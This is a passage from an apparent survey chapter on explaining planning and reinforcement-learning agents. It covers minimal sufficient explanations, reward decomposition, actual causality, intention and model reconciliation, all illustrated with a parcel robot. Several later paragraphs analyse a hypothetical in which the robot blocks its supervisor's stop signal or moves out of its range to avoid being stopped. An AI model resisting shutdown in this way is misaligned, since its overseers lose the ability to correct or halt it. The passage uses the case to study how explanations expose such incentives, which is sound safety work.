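Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest set of terms that proves an action to be the best. They start by counting how often the planner can expect to visit each state. If it starts in state s₀ and follows policy π, the expected number of visits to a state s′ is

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,\lambda(s).$$

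Here δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, and the sum adds the visits that arrive from each state s. The discount factor γ makes later visits count less. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy.

One term per state would be far too many, so Khan and colleagues use a single term for all states in which a given part of the goal function has the same value. If the parcel robot's run counts as one step, the detour has three terms that matter: the parcel arrives intact (1 × 10), it doesn't break (1 × 0), and the trip takes three legs (1 × −3).

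The method finds the smallest sufficient set by first replacing every term's reward with the lowest value that part of the goal function can take. It then restores terms one at a time, starting with those that raise the total most, until the total exceeds the value of every other action. For the parcel robot, the lowest values are 0 for delivery, −20 for breakage and −3 for time, so the detour starts at −23. Restoring "doesn't break" raises it to −3, and restoring "arrives intact" raises it to 7. These two terms are enough because 7 exceeds the corridor's value of 6.

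At p = 0.05 the robot takes the corridor, which has an expected utility of 8.25, compared with 7 for the detour. The two terms about the parcel's safety give the corridor only 6.25, less than the detour's 7, so the explanation also needs the term for the short trip, which is the corridor's only advantage.

No set of terms can justify an action that is not the best, since even the full set gives the action only its true value. The set also stays the same if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. If the explanation changes, the designer therefore knows that the model has changed in some other way.

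Khan and colleagues tested the method on two planners. One recommends pairs of elective courses to students over three academic terms, with probabilities based on the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. Because of this planner's goal function, an explanation can have at most four terms. One was enough in 134 of the starting states they tried, and two were enough in the other 48. The other planner prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, and its explanations are for caregivers. They needed between two and six of 19 possible terms in all 382 starting states. Explanations were generally longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. Once the policies were ready, an explanation took about one second for the course planner, which has 117.4 million states, and about four seconds for the hand-washing planner.

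The planner presents each term in a fixed sentence that gives the expected number of visits and compares it with those of other actions. These numbers can be hard to interpret. In one example, waiting leads to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". With a discount factor of 0.95, a person who never needed a prompt would score only about 19.9 over 100 steps. A caregiver who takes 12.71 as a count out of 100 will therefore badly misjudge the situation.

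In a study of the course planner, 37 computer science students each rated three computed explanations, for a total of 111 ratings, and also saw two explanations written by human advisers. The students understood the computed explanation without further information in 59% of cases and said that it helped them decide in 71%. They had initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these cases, though the study did not establish whether they were right to change them. The two kinds of explanation together were most convincing to 57% of the students, the advisers' alone to 32%, and the computed ones alone to 11%.

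### Comparing the plan with its rivals

Students in that study kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues let the planner show the same terms for the student's own choice. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) build the whole explanation around such comparisons in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Their example is a robot that crosses a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Its cost function is a weighted sum of these three concerns, which they call quality attributes.

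For each attribute, the planner looks for an alternative that improves that attribute by at least some minimum amount and is otherwise as good as possible. The alternatives are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other plan is better on one attribute without being worse on another. The planner then describes what it would gain and lose by switching. The parcel robot would say, "I could arrive two legs sooner by taking the corridor, but the risk of breaking the parcel would rise from 0 to 10%. The time saved is not worth the extra risk."

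This explanation uses legs and breakages instead of utility, so the supervisor can apply her own weights. If each leg lowers her utility by 2 instead of 1, the corridor is worth 5 to her and the detour 4, so she knows that the robot's goal function doesn't match her wishes. Some attributes, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit, and a total of invented penalties would mean nothing to her. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore have the robot report how many "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" places it would enter. The designer also has to choose the minimum improvement with care, because an alternative almost identical to the chosen plan shows little about the trade-off.

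They tested whether people could use these explanations to detect a mismatch. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different weights. The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. The 49 people in the control group saw each plan on a map with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw the contrastive explanation, with one to three alternatives.

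The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. For a typical participant and question, their fitted model implies these chances of a correct answer:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
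| Robot's weights match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's weights differ | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did worse than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were just as confident as when its priorities were right. The explanation also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is good evidence that seeing the rejected plans helps people judge a goal function. But the participants worked from exact prices, and a supervisor with vaguer wishes might benefit less.

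Comparison can also keep explanations short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies belief-desire-intention agents, symbolic programs that choose actions according to their beliefs and goals. The median length of the contrastive explanations did not increase as the full explanations grew longer. In the paper's user evaluation, contrastive explanations increased people's trust in the system, their confidence that it was correct and how well they felt they understood it. These are weaker measures than the correct answers that Sukkerd and colleagues counted, since a person can trust an explanation and still misunderstand it. The paper also recommends letting users name the alternative, because a comparison with a plan they never expected doesn't answer their question. Their expectations depend on their own beliefs about the world.

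### Reward decomposition

The same split works for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent often learns a number Q(s,a), the total reward it expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. In *reward decomposition* it learns a separate number for each type of reward *c*:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

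The differences Δ explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂. For the parcel robot, they are listed in the last column of the table at the start of this section.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shortens the list to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. At p = 0.2 the explanation needs both advantages of the detour, because the 2 units for avoided breakage only equal the lost time. At p = 0.3 the avoided breakage counts for 3 units and is enough alone. The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary, which here are the two extra legs.

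Khan and colleagues' method would still list two terms at p = 0.3, because it assigns the worst possible value to every term it omits. It would leave out the extra legs, so the version that includes this disadvantage is more useful to a supervisor annoyed by the delay.

The parts have to describe the policy that the agent will follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an earlier learning method can fail because it optimises each part separately. For the parcel robot, this method would add the time from the corridor (−1) to the delivery and breakage from the detour (10 and 0) and get 9, which neither route can achieve. In their grid world, an agent of this kind stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall, because one part of its estimate was computed as if it would take the treasure next and another as if it would fetch some gold first. They prove that updating every part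 according to the best *overall* action converges to the correct values when the values are stored in a table. A planner with an explicit model can avoid the problem by choosing its plan first and then computing all the parts for that plan.

The decomposition can show designers faults in the goal function. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with extra rewards for flying slowly and approaching the landing pad, which designers add to speed up learning. Close to the ground, the agents' decisions should have depended mostly on avoiding a crash, but the decomposition showed that the extra rewards determined almost all of them.

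Results with non-experts are mixed. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw bars for six types of expected reward, maps of what the agent was paying attention to, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking units on its own side, though it never seemed to attack them when it had a choice. The agent had learned to expect these penalties while it was still trying random actions, so the bars described a policy it no longer followed.

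The bars helped less with predicting the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed people. The benefit was clearer in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), but participants there only had to judge which of two rewards mattered more to an agent, which is what reward bars show most directly. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both a driving game and Pacman, and adding summaries of the agent's behaviour gave no further overall improvement.

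### What the terms leave out

The terms depend on how the designer divided the goal function. Suppose she had written one part for the parcel's condition, worth 10 if intact and −20 if broken, instead of separate parts for delivery and breakage. The robot would make the same choices, but at p = 0.2 the detour would have a single advantage of 3, enough on its own to outweigh the lost time. If the goal function is a single block of code, somebody has to divide it first. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to divide the code into named components, given a short description of the system. A program can check that the components add up to the original, but not that the names describe them well. The split also assumes that the goal function is a sum of separate parts. If the value of a delivery depended on its condition and speed in combination, there would be no unique share for each.

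When a plan runs to hundreds of steps, its total value doesn't show when each reward arrives. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the value by time step as well as by type of reward. For the parcel robot, the corridor brings 6 on the first leg, while the detour brings −1, −1 and then 9 over three legs. A supervisor who needs the parcel within two legs can see from this split that the detour is too slow, but she couldn't tell from the totals of 6 and 7.

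If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a list that stops after H steps can omit up to γ^H/(1 − γ) of the expected utility. With a discount factor of 0.95, a list of 20 steps can omit up to 7.2 units out of a possible 20. A list of 100 steps omits at most 0.12, but with three types of reward it contains 300 numbers. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) shortens the explanation by covering only *critical states*, where the choice of action makes a large difference. Another option is to divide the task into subtasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes work that combines this with reward decomposition, so that the agent can explain both its overall policy and its individual actions.

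A correct account of the sum also doesn't show that the goal is right. If the goal function has no part for disturbing people in the meeting room, the robot will justify its shortcut by the time saved and list nothing against it. Most of the students who still disagreed with the course planner after reading its explanation cared about something the planner didn't model. The advisers had the same objection, since they also consider a student's interests and career plans. A short explanation can make such gaps harder to notice, because when a minimal set of terms leaves out a concern, the supervisor can't tell whether it was too small to matter or absent from the goal function.

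Showing her the whole function may not be enough either. In the user study of *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. Of those who saw only the functions, 55% did no better than random choice.

If she finds a wrong weight, the split makes it easier to correct. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives each part of the reward a multiplier that a designer can change even after training. With the multiplier for time set to zero, the parcel robot's expected utility is 10 for the detour and 7 for the corridor. A learned agent's stored values still come from a policy it chose under the old multipliers, whereas a planner with an explicit model can plan again with the new ones.

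The terms also don't show how a plan achieves its results. *TREX* (2026) criticises explanations that list only the total for each objective for this reason, and instead attributes the trade-offs to patterns in the agent's behaviour. The omission matters most for control. For example, suppose the robot blocks its supervisor's stop signal when there is a 30% chance that she would otherwise have stopped it. Compared with leaving the signal alone, blocking gains 3 in expected delivery value and loses 0.9 for time and 1 for the blocking itself, a net gain of 1.1. If she asks for its reasons, the robot can truthfully answer that blocking leads to more deliveries. But she needs the causal path from the signal to the deliveries to see that the extra ones come from the runs she would have stopped.

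## Explaining a choice by its causes

A planner with a causal model can trace a path like the one from the blocked signal to the extra deliveries. To name the causes of a particular choice or result, it also needs a definition of "cause" that a program can check.

### What counts as a cause

The traditional test is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, the parcel robot's belief about the floor caused its decision to take the detour. The robot put the probability of a wet floor at 0.2, which made the corridor worth 6, less than the detour's 7. If it had put the probability at 0.1, the corridor would have been worth 7.5 and the robot would have taken the corridor.

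The but-for test fails when two things are each enough to bring about the result. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where one match would burn it all down. The forest would have burned without the first match, and it would have burned without the second, so by this test neither is a cause. The same problem arises if the robot sees a wet-floor sign and also gets a radio message from the cleaner that the floor is wet, when either would have sent it on the detour.

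Halpern and Pearl therefore apply the test under altered circumstances. An event C is an *actual cause* of an event E if it meets these conditions:

1. C and E both happened.
2. It is possible to hold some other variables at chosen values so that changing C then prevents E.
3. With those variables held and C unchanged, E still happens, even after resetting any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
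4. C contains nothing superfluous.

We test the sign by holding the radio message at "not sent". The robot still takes the detour with the sign but would take the corridor without it, so the sign is a cause. The message is a cause by the same reasoning. "The sign is up and the parcel is blue" fails the fourth condition.

The third condition rules out a candidate cause if the altered circumstances alone would change the choice. Without this condition, the robot's paint could count as a cause of the detour, because a robot of another colour would take the corridor if there were no sign and no message. But this robot would also take the corridor in those circumstances, so its colour is not a cause.

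Only endogenous variables can be causes, since the definition takes the context as given. In Halpern and Pearl's forest fire example, the modeller can treat oxygen as part of the context, and then no explanation of the fire will mention it. The designer of a planner makes the same kind of choice, which determines in advance which causes can appear in the planner's explanations.

### Causes of the choice and causes of the result

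Suppose the robot puts the probability at 0.1 and takes the corridor, but the floor is wet, so it slips and the parcel breaks. The wet floor is a cause of the breakage, though the robot can report this only if the designer has made the floor an endogenous variable. The wet floor is not a cause of the choice, because the robot couldn't see it. The robot's belief is a cause of both the choice and the breakage, since if it had put the probability at 0.2, it would have taken the detour and the parcel would have survived.

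The distinction matters to a supervisor who wants to act on an explanation. "I took the detour because the sign was up" is true, but the sign affects the parcel only through the robot's decision. If the supervisor takes the sign down, the next robot will use the corridor while it is still wet.

The causes of a good result are harder to find. Suppose the robot takes the detour, the parcel arrives intact, and the corridor turns out to have been dry. The detour seems to have made no difference to the parcel's safety. It can still be a cause under the 2001 definition, which allows the floor to be held at "wet" and the footing at "fails". With those values, the parcel breaks in the corridor and survives on the detour. Halpern later modified the definition so that other variables can be held only at their actual values. Since the floor was dry, the detour is not a cause under the modified definition.

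The modified definition still gives odd results when several agents respond to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the antidote go in, and the victim survives. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival because the poison would have killed the victim without it, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee if there had been no antidote.

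The same thing can happen with the parcel. The cleaner lays a rubber mat on a wet floor, and the robot sees it and takes the corridor. If the route is held fixed and the mat is removed, the parcel breaks, so the mat is a cause of the safe delivery. Yet without the mat, the robot would have taken the detour and still delivered the parcel safely, but more slowly.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two conditions to exclude such verdicts, and a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They tested how often the modified definition breaks the conditions in the card game Goofspiel. In most games of a version with 12 actions per game, at least two actions violated one of the conditions under the modified definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. The largest total change in the players' shares of responsibility after correcting the verdicts ranged from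 50% to 112%, depending on the method of assigning responsibility. A planner and its supervisor also respond to each other, so a log of the causes of failures could list the wrong one.

Transition probabilities alone also don't determine what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose that with rubber wheels, too, the robot breaks half the parcels it carries over a wet floor. It crosses on its ordinary wheels and the parcel breaks. If both kinds of wheel slip on the same patches, rubber wheels would not have saved the parcel. If they slip independently, rubber wheels would have had a 50% chance of saving it, and if each kind grips exactly where the other slips, they would have saved it. All three causal models fit the same table of probabilities, so the designer has to choose among them on other grounds.

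### Searching the calculation for causes

The belief that p is 0.2 is one of many causes of the detour. The robot would also have taken the corridor if the detour had been five legs long, or if the penalty for a breakage had been less than 10. Almost any number in the calculation can be a cause, so the planner has to search for causes and then rank them.

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, do this by turning a Markov decision process into a causal model of the *calculation* that picks the action. They use two graphs. In one, the state variables determine the state, and the state determines the action under a fixed policy. This graph can explain why the policy gives this action here, but not why the planner has that policy. The other graph contains the equations that produce the policy, so rewards and transition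 probabilities determine the values of states, which in turn determine the action. Between them, the graphs provide four kinds of explanation:

| Kind of cause | The parcel robot's answer |
|---|---|
| State variable | "The wet-floor sign is up." |
| Reward | "A broken parcel costs 20." |
| Transition probability | "A wet floor breaks the parcel half the time." |
| Value of a later state | "Being in a wet corridor with this parcel is worth little." |

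Their exact algorithm starts from the action and works backwards through the graph one layer at a time. It finds the sets of variables in the nearest layer that cause the action, treats those as the events to explain, and looks for their causes in the next layer. For state variables they also give a simpler algorithm, MeanRESP, which finds causes and scores their responsibility:

1. Pick a variable, or a set of variables, to test.
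2. Give new values to some number β of the other variables, and reject any setting that changes the action by itself.
3. Under each remaining setting, find the share of the tested variable's possible values that would change the action.
4. Average these shares over all the settings tried and divide by 1 + β. Start with β = 0 and stop at the first β that gives a score above zero.

If the sign alone decides the route, one of its two values would change the action, so it scores 1/2. If the robot has also received the radio message, changing the sign has no effect unless the message changes too. The sign then scores 1/2 for one value of the message and 0 for the other. The average is 1/4, and dividing by 2 gives 1/8.

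The same scoring applies to rewards. Let the reward for a broken parcel range from −20 to 10, the lowest and highest values in the parcel robot's goal function. At p = 0.2, the robot switches to the corridor if this reward is above −10, which covers two thirds of the range, so the score is 0.67. Once the robot has seen the sign, p is about 0.82, and it would avoid the corridor even if the reward for a broken parcel were 0. It would switch only if the reward were above about 5, so the score drops to 0.16. The reward of −20 for a broken parcel therefore explains the first detour well but the second poorly.

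But the scores depend heavily on the range allowed for rewards. In their example, Nashed and colleagues let rewards vary from −100 to 100. With that range, the parcel robot's two scores would be 0.55 and 0.47, and the difference between the two detours would almost disappear.

The search can also be slow. With n state variables, MeanRESP's worst-case running time grows as 2²ⁿ times the number of states. The office robot, with six variables and 400 states, needs about 1.6 million steps, which is easy, but thirty yes-or-no variables would need about 10²⁷. The exact algorithm's running time is also exponential, and its graph can have a separate variable for every reward and every transition. Nashed and colleagues note that MeanRESP is usually much faster than its worst case, because it stops early and most states lead to only a few others. For large problems they suggest sampling the settings,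 limiting how many other variables may change, or keeping only the most influential variables at each layer. The exact method also requires a problem with a finite number of steps, so for an endless one they cut the graph off at a chosen horizon.

They tried the method on a robot that moves through a grid towards one of four goals and can stop for repairs. In one case the robot turned left at a junction, even though this gave it a 0.6 probability of reaching a goal worth −50. The search found that a different goal, worth 80, contributed most to the decision. The choice makes sense because the expected gain of 0.4 × 80 = 32 slightly outweighs the expected loss of 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the goals on the right were probably worse.

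In another case, the designers had set the reward for a repair to 2 instead of −1. The robot found that it could get repaired over and over without ever reaching the goal worth 80, so that goal was no longer a cause of the left turn. An explanation that omits the obvious goal is a warning that something is wrong with the goal function.

To see which explanations people prefer, Nashed and colleagues recruited 189 people in the United States and Canada. Each watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four came from the causal method, one of each kind. The other three came from earlier methods, including Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations. For each kind of information that an earlier method covered, people preferred the causal version. The overall order was:

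1. causal explanations by state variables and by later values (tied)
2. an earlier method that uses state variables
3. causal explanations by rewards and by transition probabilities (tied)
4. Khan and colleagues' method, which uses rewards
5. an earlier method that uses transition probabilities

The kind of information seems to have mattered at least as much as the method, since a non-causal explanation about the car's surroundings ranked above a causal one about its rewards. The causal explanations were also sometimes more detailed. In one example, the earlier method's explanation was only that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something within two seconds and that the right lane was empty. The ranking shows which explanations people preferred, but it doesn't test whether they understood the car any better.

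In a longer version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) compare MeanRESP with Shapley values, a popular way to divide credit among the inputs of a machine-learning model. They object that common tools of this kind score one variable at a time and so miss cases where several variables have to change together.

### From an action to its goal

A supervisor who asks why the robot blocked her signal wants to know what the robot expected to gain by it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer such questions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* by following the arrows of a causal graph forward from the action to the rewards. In their *action influence model*, each arrow is labelled with an action and has its own equation, because a variable's causes can differ from one action to another.

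The full explanation of an action is the causal chain from the action to the rewards. Since this chain can be long, Madumal and colleagues keep only the variable that the action changes directly and the variables just before the reward. To answer "why not action B?", they simulate B, compare the two chains, and report only the differences. For example, an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II can explain that it built a supply depot instead of barracks because it needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

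A shortened causal chain can omit what the supervisor needs to know. In the parcel robot's full chain, blocking makes the signal fail, so nothing interrupts the run, and the robot delivers the parcel and gets the payoff. The shortened chain includes the failed signal and the delivery but omits the uninterrupted run, the link that concerns her control. A designer could require the robot to report every link that involves the supervisor, however long the explanation becomes.

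Madumal and colleagues built their method for agents that learn by trial and error without a model of the world. A person draws the causal graph by hand, and the program fits the equations to the agent's experience during training. In six test environments, the fitted models were accurate enough to predict what the agent would do next. But the agent doesn't use the causal model to choose its actions, so the explanation describes how those actions affect the world, not how the agent chose them. A planner that chooses its actions with a causal model can apply the same method to that model.

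In a test of the explanations, 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II, with different groups receiving explanations from the causal model or from one of two baseline models. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people given causal explanations predicted the agent's actions significantly better and were significantly more satisfied with the explanations, but did not trust the agent significantly more. This is a good result for the method, because people who can predict an agent better should trust it more only if what they have learned about it is reassuring.

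### Diagnosing and acting

Another way to answer "why not B?" is to describe a world in which the agent would have done B. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in research on agents that learn from rewards. For the parcel robot, a short calculation shows that it would have taken the corridor if p had been below 0.133.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce such answers for an agent whose policy is a neural network. The agent has a world model, a second network that predicts what each action will lead to. The paper adds a *reverse* world model, which takes the result of the action the user expected and generates an image of the situation that should have come before it. The user can compare this image with the real situation to see what would have to change.

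Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. For each of four failures, they had to pick the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right. The 37 people who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 who didn't. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% of those with the images and 3% of those without them identified. The people who saw the images also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others.

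This is strong evidence that the images help people diagnose a failure, but the task was well suited to the images. The missing object appears in the image of the expected kitchen and not in the real one, so people could often succeed by spotting the difference. Singh and colleagues had also trained the agents to be unusually brittle, so that they would fail when anything moved. Unlike in the StarCraft study, participants' trust also rose, but they had just watched four failures, so it is doubtful whether the rise is an improvement.

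A planner's explanation may also have to help somebody carry out a task. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on directions for finding treasure in a maze. Fifty people who could see the whole map wrote 1,200 messages for partners who would see only the area around them. To score a message, the researchers had a language model translate it into guidance for a simulated agent. A message scored well if the agent reached the treasure reliably and by a short path, and rarely needed a new translation.

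The scores agreed with people's judgments and behaviour. Another 50 people rated high-scoring messages as more helpful. In the main test, 150 people searched with a message, and their paths were on average 7.7 steps shorter than those of 50 people who searched without one. Each increase in message quality, from bad to medium and from medium to good, shortened paths by another 3.7 steps.

Instructions led to shorter paths than messages that only described where the treasure was. People rated messages that combined the two highest, though the advantage over instructions alone was not significant overall. The advantage was larger on harder maps, where a person who has taken a wrong turn needs to know the goal's location to recover. The messages were human directions to a place rather than a planner's reasons for a choice, so the results bear only indirectly on the parcel robot. They still suggest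 that if the robot asks a colleague to finish its delivery, it should give the destination as well as the turns.

### Intended and foreseen effects

A causal chain lists the effects of an action without showing which of them the planner was trying to bring about. Suppose the robot's model correctly predicts that blocking the stop signal will also cut off the phones in the building. The robot foresaw both effects, but only one was its reason for acting.

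*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal model and a utility function to define the difference between intended outcomes and side effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

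For a single outcome O, the test is

$$EU(a) \le EU(a', O_a)$$

where *a* is the chosen action, *a′* is the alternative and Oₐ is the value that O would have under *a*. The parcel robot expects 6 from blocking the signal and 4.9 from leaving it alone. If the signal were certain to fail anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 7, so the robot intends the signal to fail. If the phones were certain to go dead anyway, leaving the signal alone would still be worth 4.9, so it does not intend to cut them off.

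An agent may have several reasons for a choice, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore let a set of outcomes count as the reasons, provided that every one of them is needed to make the alternative as good as the chosen action. Suppose the basement route takes only two legs, and the stop signal doesn't reach it. The basement is worth 8 both to the ordinary fixed-goal robot, which predicts that its supervisor will press the button in 30% of runs, and to Holtman's planner, whose model gives the button no effect. Both take the basement instead of the detour. The table shows what the detour would be worth to each if it had the basement's advantages.

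| Guaranteed on the detour | Fixed-goal robot | Holtman's planner |
|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 4.9 | 7 |
| no signal | 7 | 7 |
| a two-leg trip | 5.6 | 8 |
| both | 8 | 8 |

For the fixed-goal robot, the detour would be as good as the basement only if both the shorter trip and the loss of the signal were guaranteed, so it intends both. For Holtman's planner, guaranteeing the shorter trip is enough, so losing the signal is a side effect. The supervisor cannot stop either robot in the basement, but she can use the definition to work out what to fix. If she extends the signal to the basement, the fixed-goal robot has a reason to look for another place out of range, but Holtman's planner does not.

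Intention can also depend on circumstances the agent doesn't control. The fixed-goal robot intends to lose the signal only in the runs where its supervisor would have pressed the button, because the signal makes no difference in the other runs. Ward and colleagues account for this in the full definition by applying each guarantee only in the circumstances where it is needed.

Ward and colleagues developed their definition of intention from an earlier one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under the earlier definition, as they restate it, an agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to influence the relevant variable, and the outcome is possible and the best the agent could get. This gives the wrong result for a video recommender that tries to keep people watching. Its best outcome is a user who falls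 asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. The recommender therefore intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, whereas under the newer definition it intends this only when its recommendations make the difference to whether they watch.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. They also prove that intention requires a path in the causal graph from the decision through the outcome to utility. Instrumental control incentives have the same condition, so a designer can use one diagram to look for both intentions and incentives.

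Because the test uses the agent's own model, it identifies the agent's reasons even when the model is wrong. If the parcel robot's model doesn't include the phones, the robot neither intends nor foresees that they will go dead. A lack of intention does not excuse a foreseen harm, however. In law, *indirect intent* covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what a person directly intends. A supervisor therefore needs the robot to list the harmful side effects it predicts as well as the outcomes it intends, even those side effects its goal function gives no weight.

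If nobody can inspect the agent's model, Ward and colleagues infer its intentions from behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. This test agrees with the first definition if the agent always acts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They apply it to experiments with a video game in which an agent had learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

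The test can mislead when an agent changes its behaviour for some other reason. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive. It complied, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him. A more likely reason is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. A supervisor who can inspect a planner's goal function and model can avoid this ambiguity by computing the two expected utilities directly.

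## Explaining a plan to someone with a different model

The supervisor also has a model of the world, and she judges the robot's choices by it. Suppose she believes that the corridor floor is dry. In her model the corridor is worth 9 and the detour 7, so the detour looks foolish. Telling her that a broken parcel lowers utility by 20 or that wet floors break parcels won't help, because she already knows both. She doesn't know that the floor is wet a fifth of the time. Once she corrects that belief, the corridor's value falls to 6 in her model and she would choose the detour herself.

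### Reconciling two models

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanations of plans as corrections of this kind and call the process *model reconciliation*. The planner compares its own model with the person's model, M_H. It then looks for the smallest set of changes 𝓔 that makes its plan π the best one in the corrected model:

$$\min |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad EU_{M_H+\mathcal{E}}(\pi) \ge EU_{M_H+\mathcal{E}}(\pi') \ \text{ for every plan } \pi'$$

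Each change has to bring the person's model closer to the planner's. The paper deals with plans whose effects are certain, so its best plan is the one with the lowest cost, but the same definition works with expected utility. If the explanation shows only that the plan would succeed, the supervisor could still ask why the robot didn't take the corridor.

The changes can be to the rules for actions as well as to the facts. In the paper's example, a robot called Fetch has to fold its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Folding the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up a block, fold its arm, move, and put the block down. To a person who knows none of this, folding the arm looks like a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a folded arm.

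To find it, the planner searches through models instead of plans. It starts from the person's model, tries single corrections and then combinations, and stops at the first model in which its plan is the best. It prioritizes corrections that involve actions in its own plan or in the plan the person expects. Every model it tests is a new planning problem, so the search can be slow. In a standard block-stacking test domain, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten.

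### Corrections that stay valid

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she finds out that Fetch also has to lower its torso before moving. She doesn't know that folding the arm does this, so she expects a separate step for the torso, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Telling her earlier that folding the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso would have prevented this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if the plan remains the best no matter what further true corrections the person makes to their model.

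To find the shortest monotonic explanation, the planner starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unmentioned. If leaving out two differences makes the plan look wrong, every larger set containing both is also unsafe, so the planner can skip it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, the planner examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

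| Test domain | Differences between the models | Shortest explanation | Shortest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The researchers made the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model, so real misunderstandings might need longer or shorter explanations. The method also assumes that the planner knows the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan in it. A supervisor might have every fact right and still not see that the detour is better. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats this as a separate problem. The planner can help her by answering questions about particular alternatives or by giving her a simplified model.

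### Two studies with people

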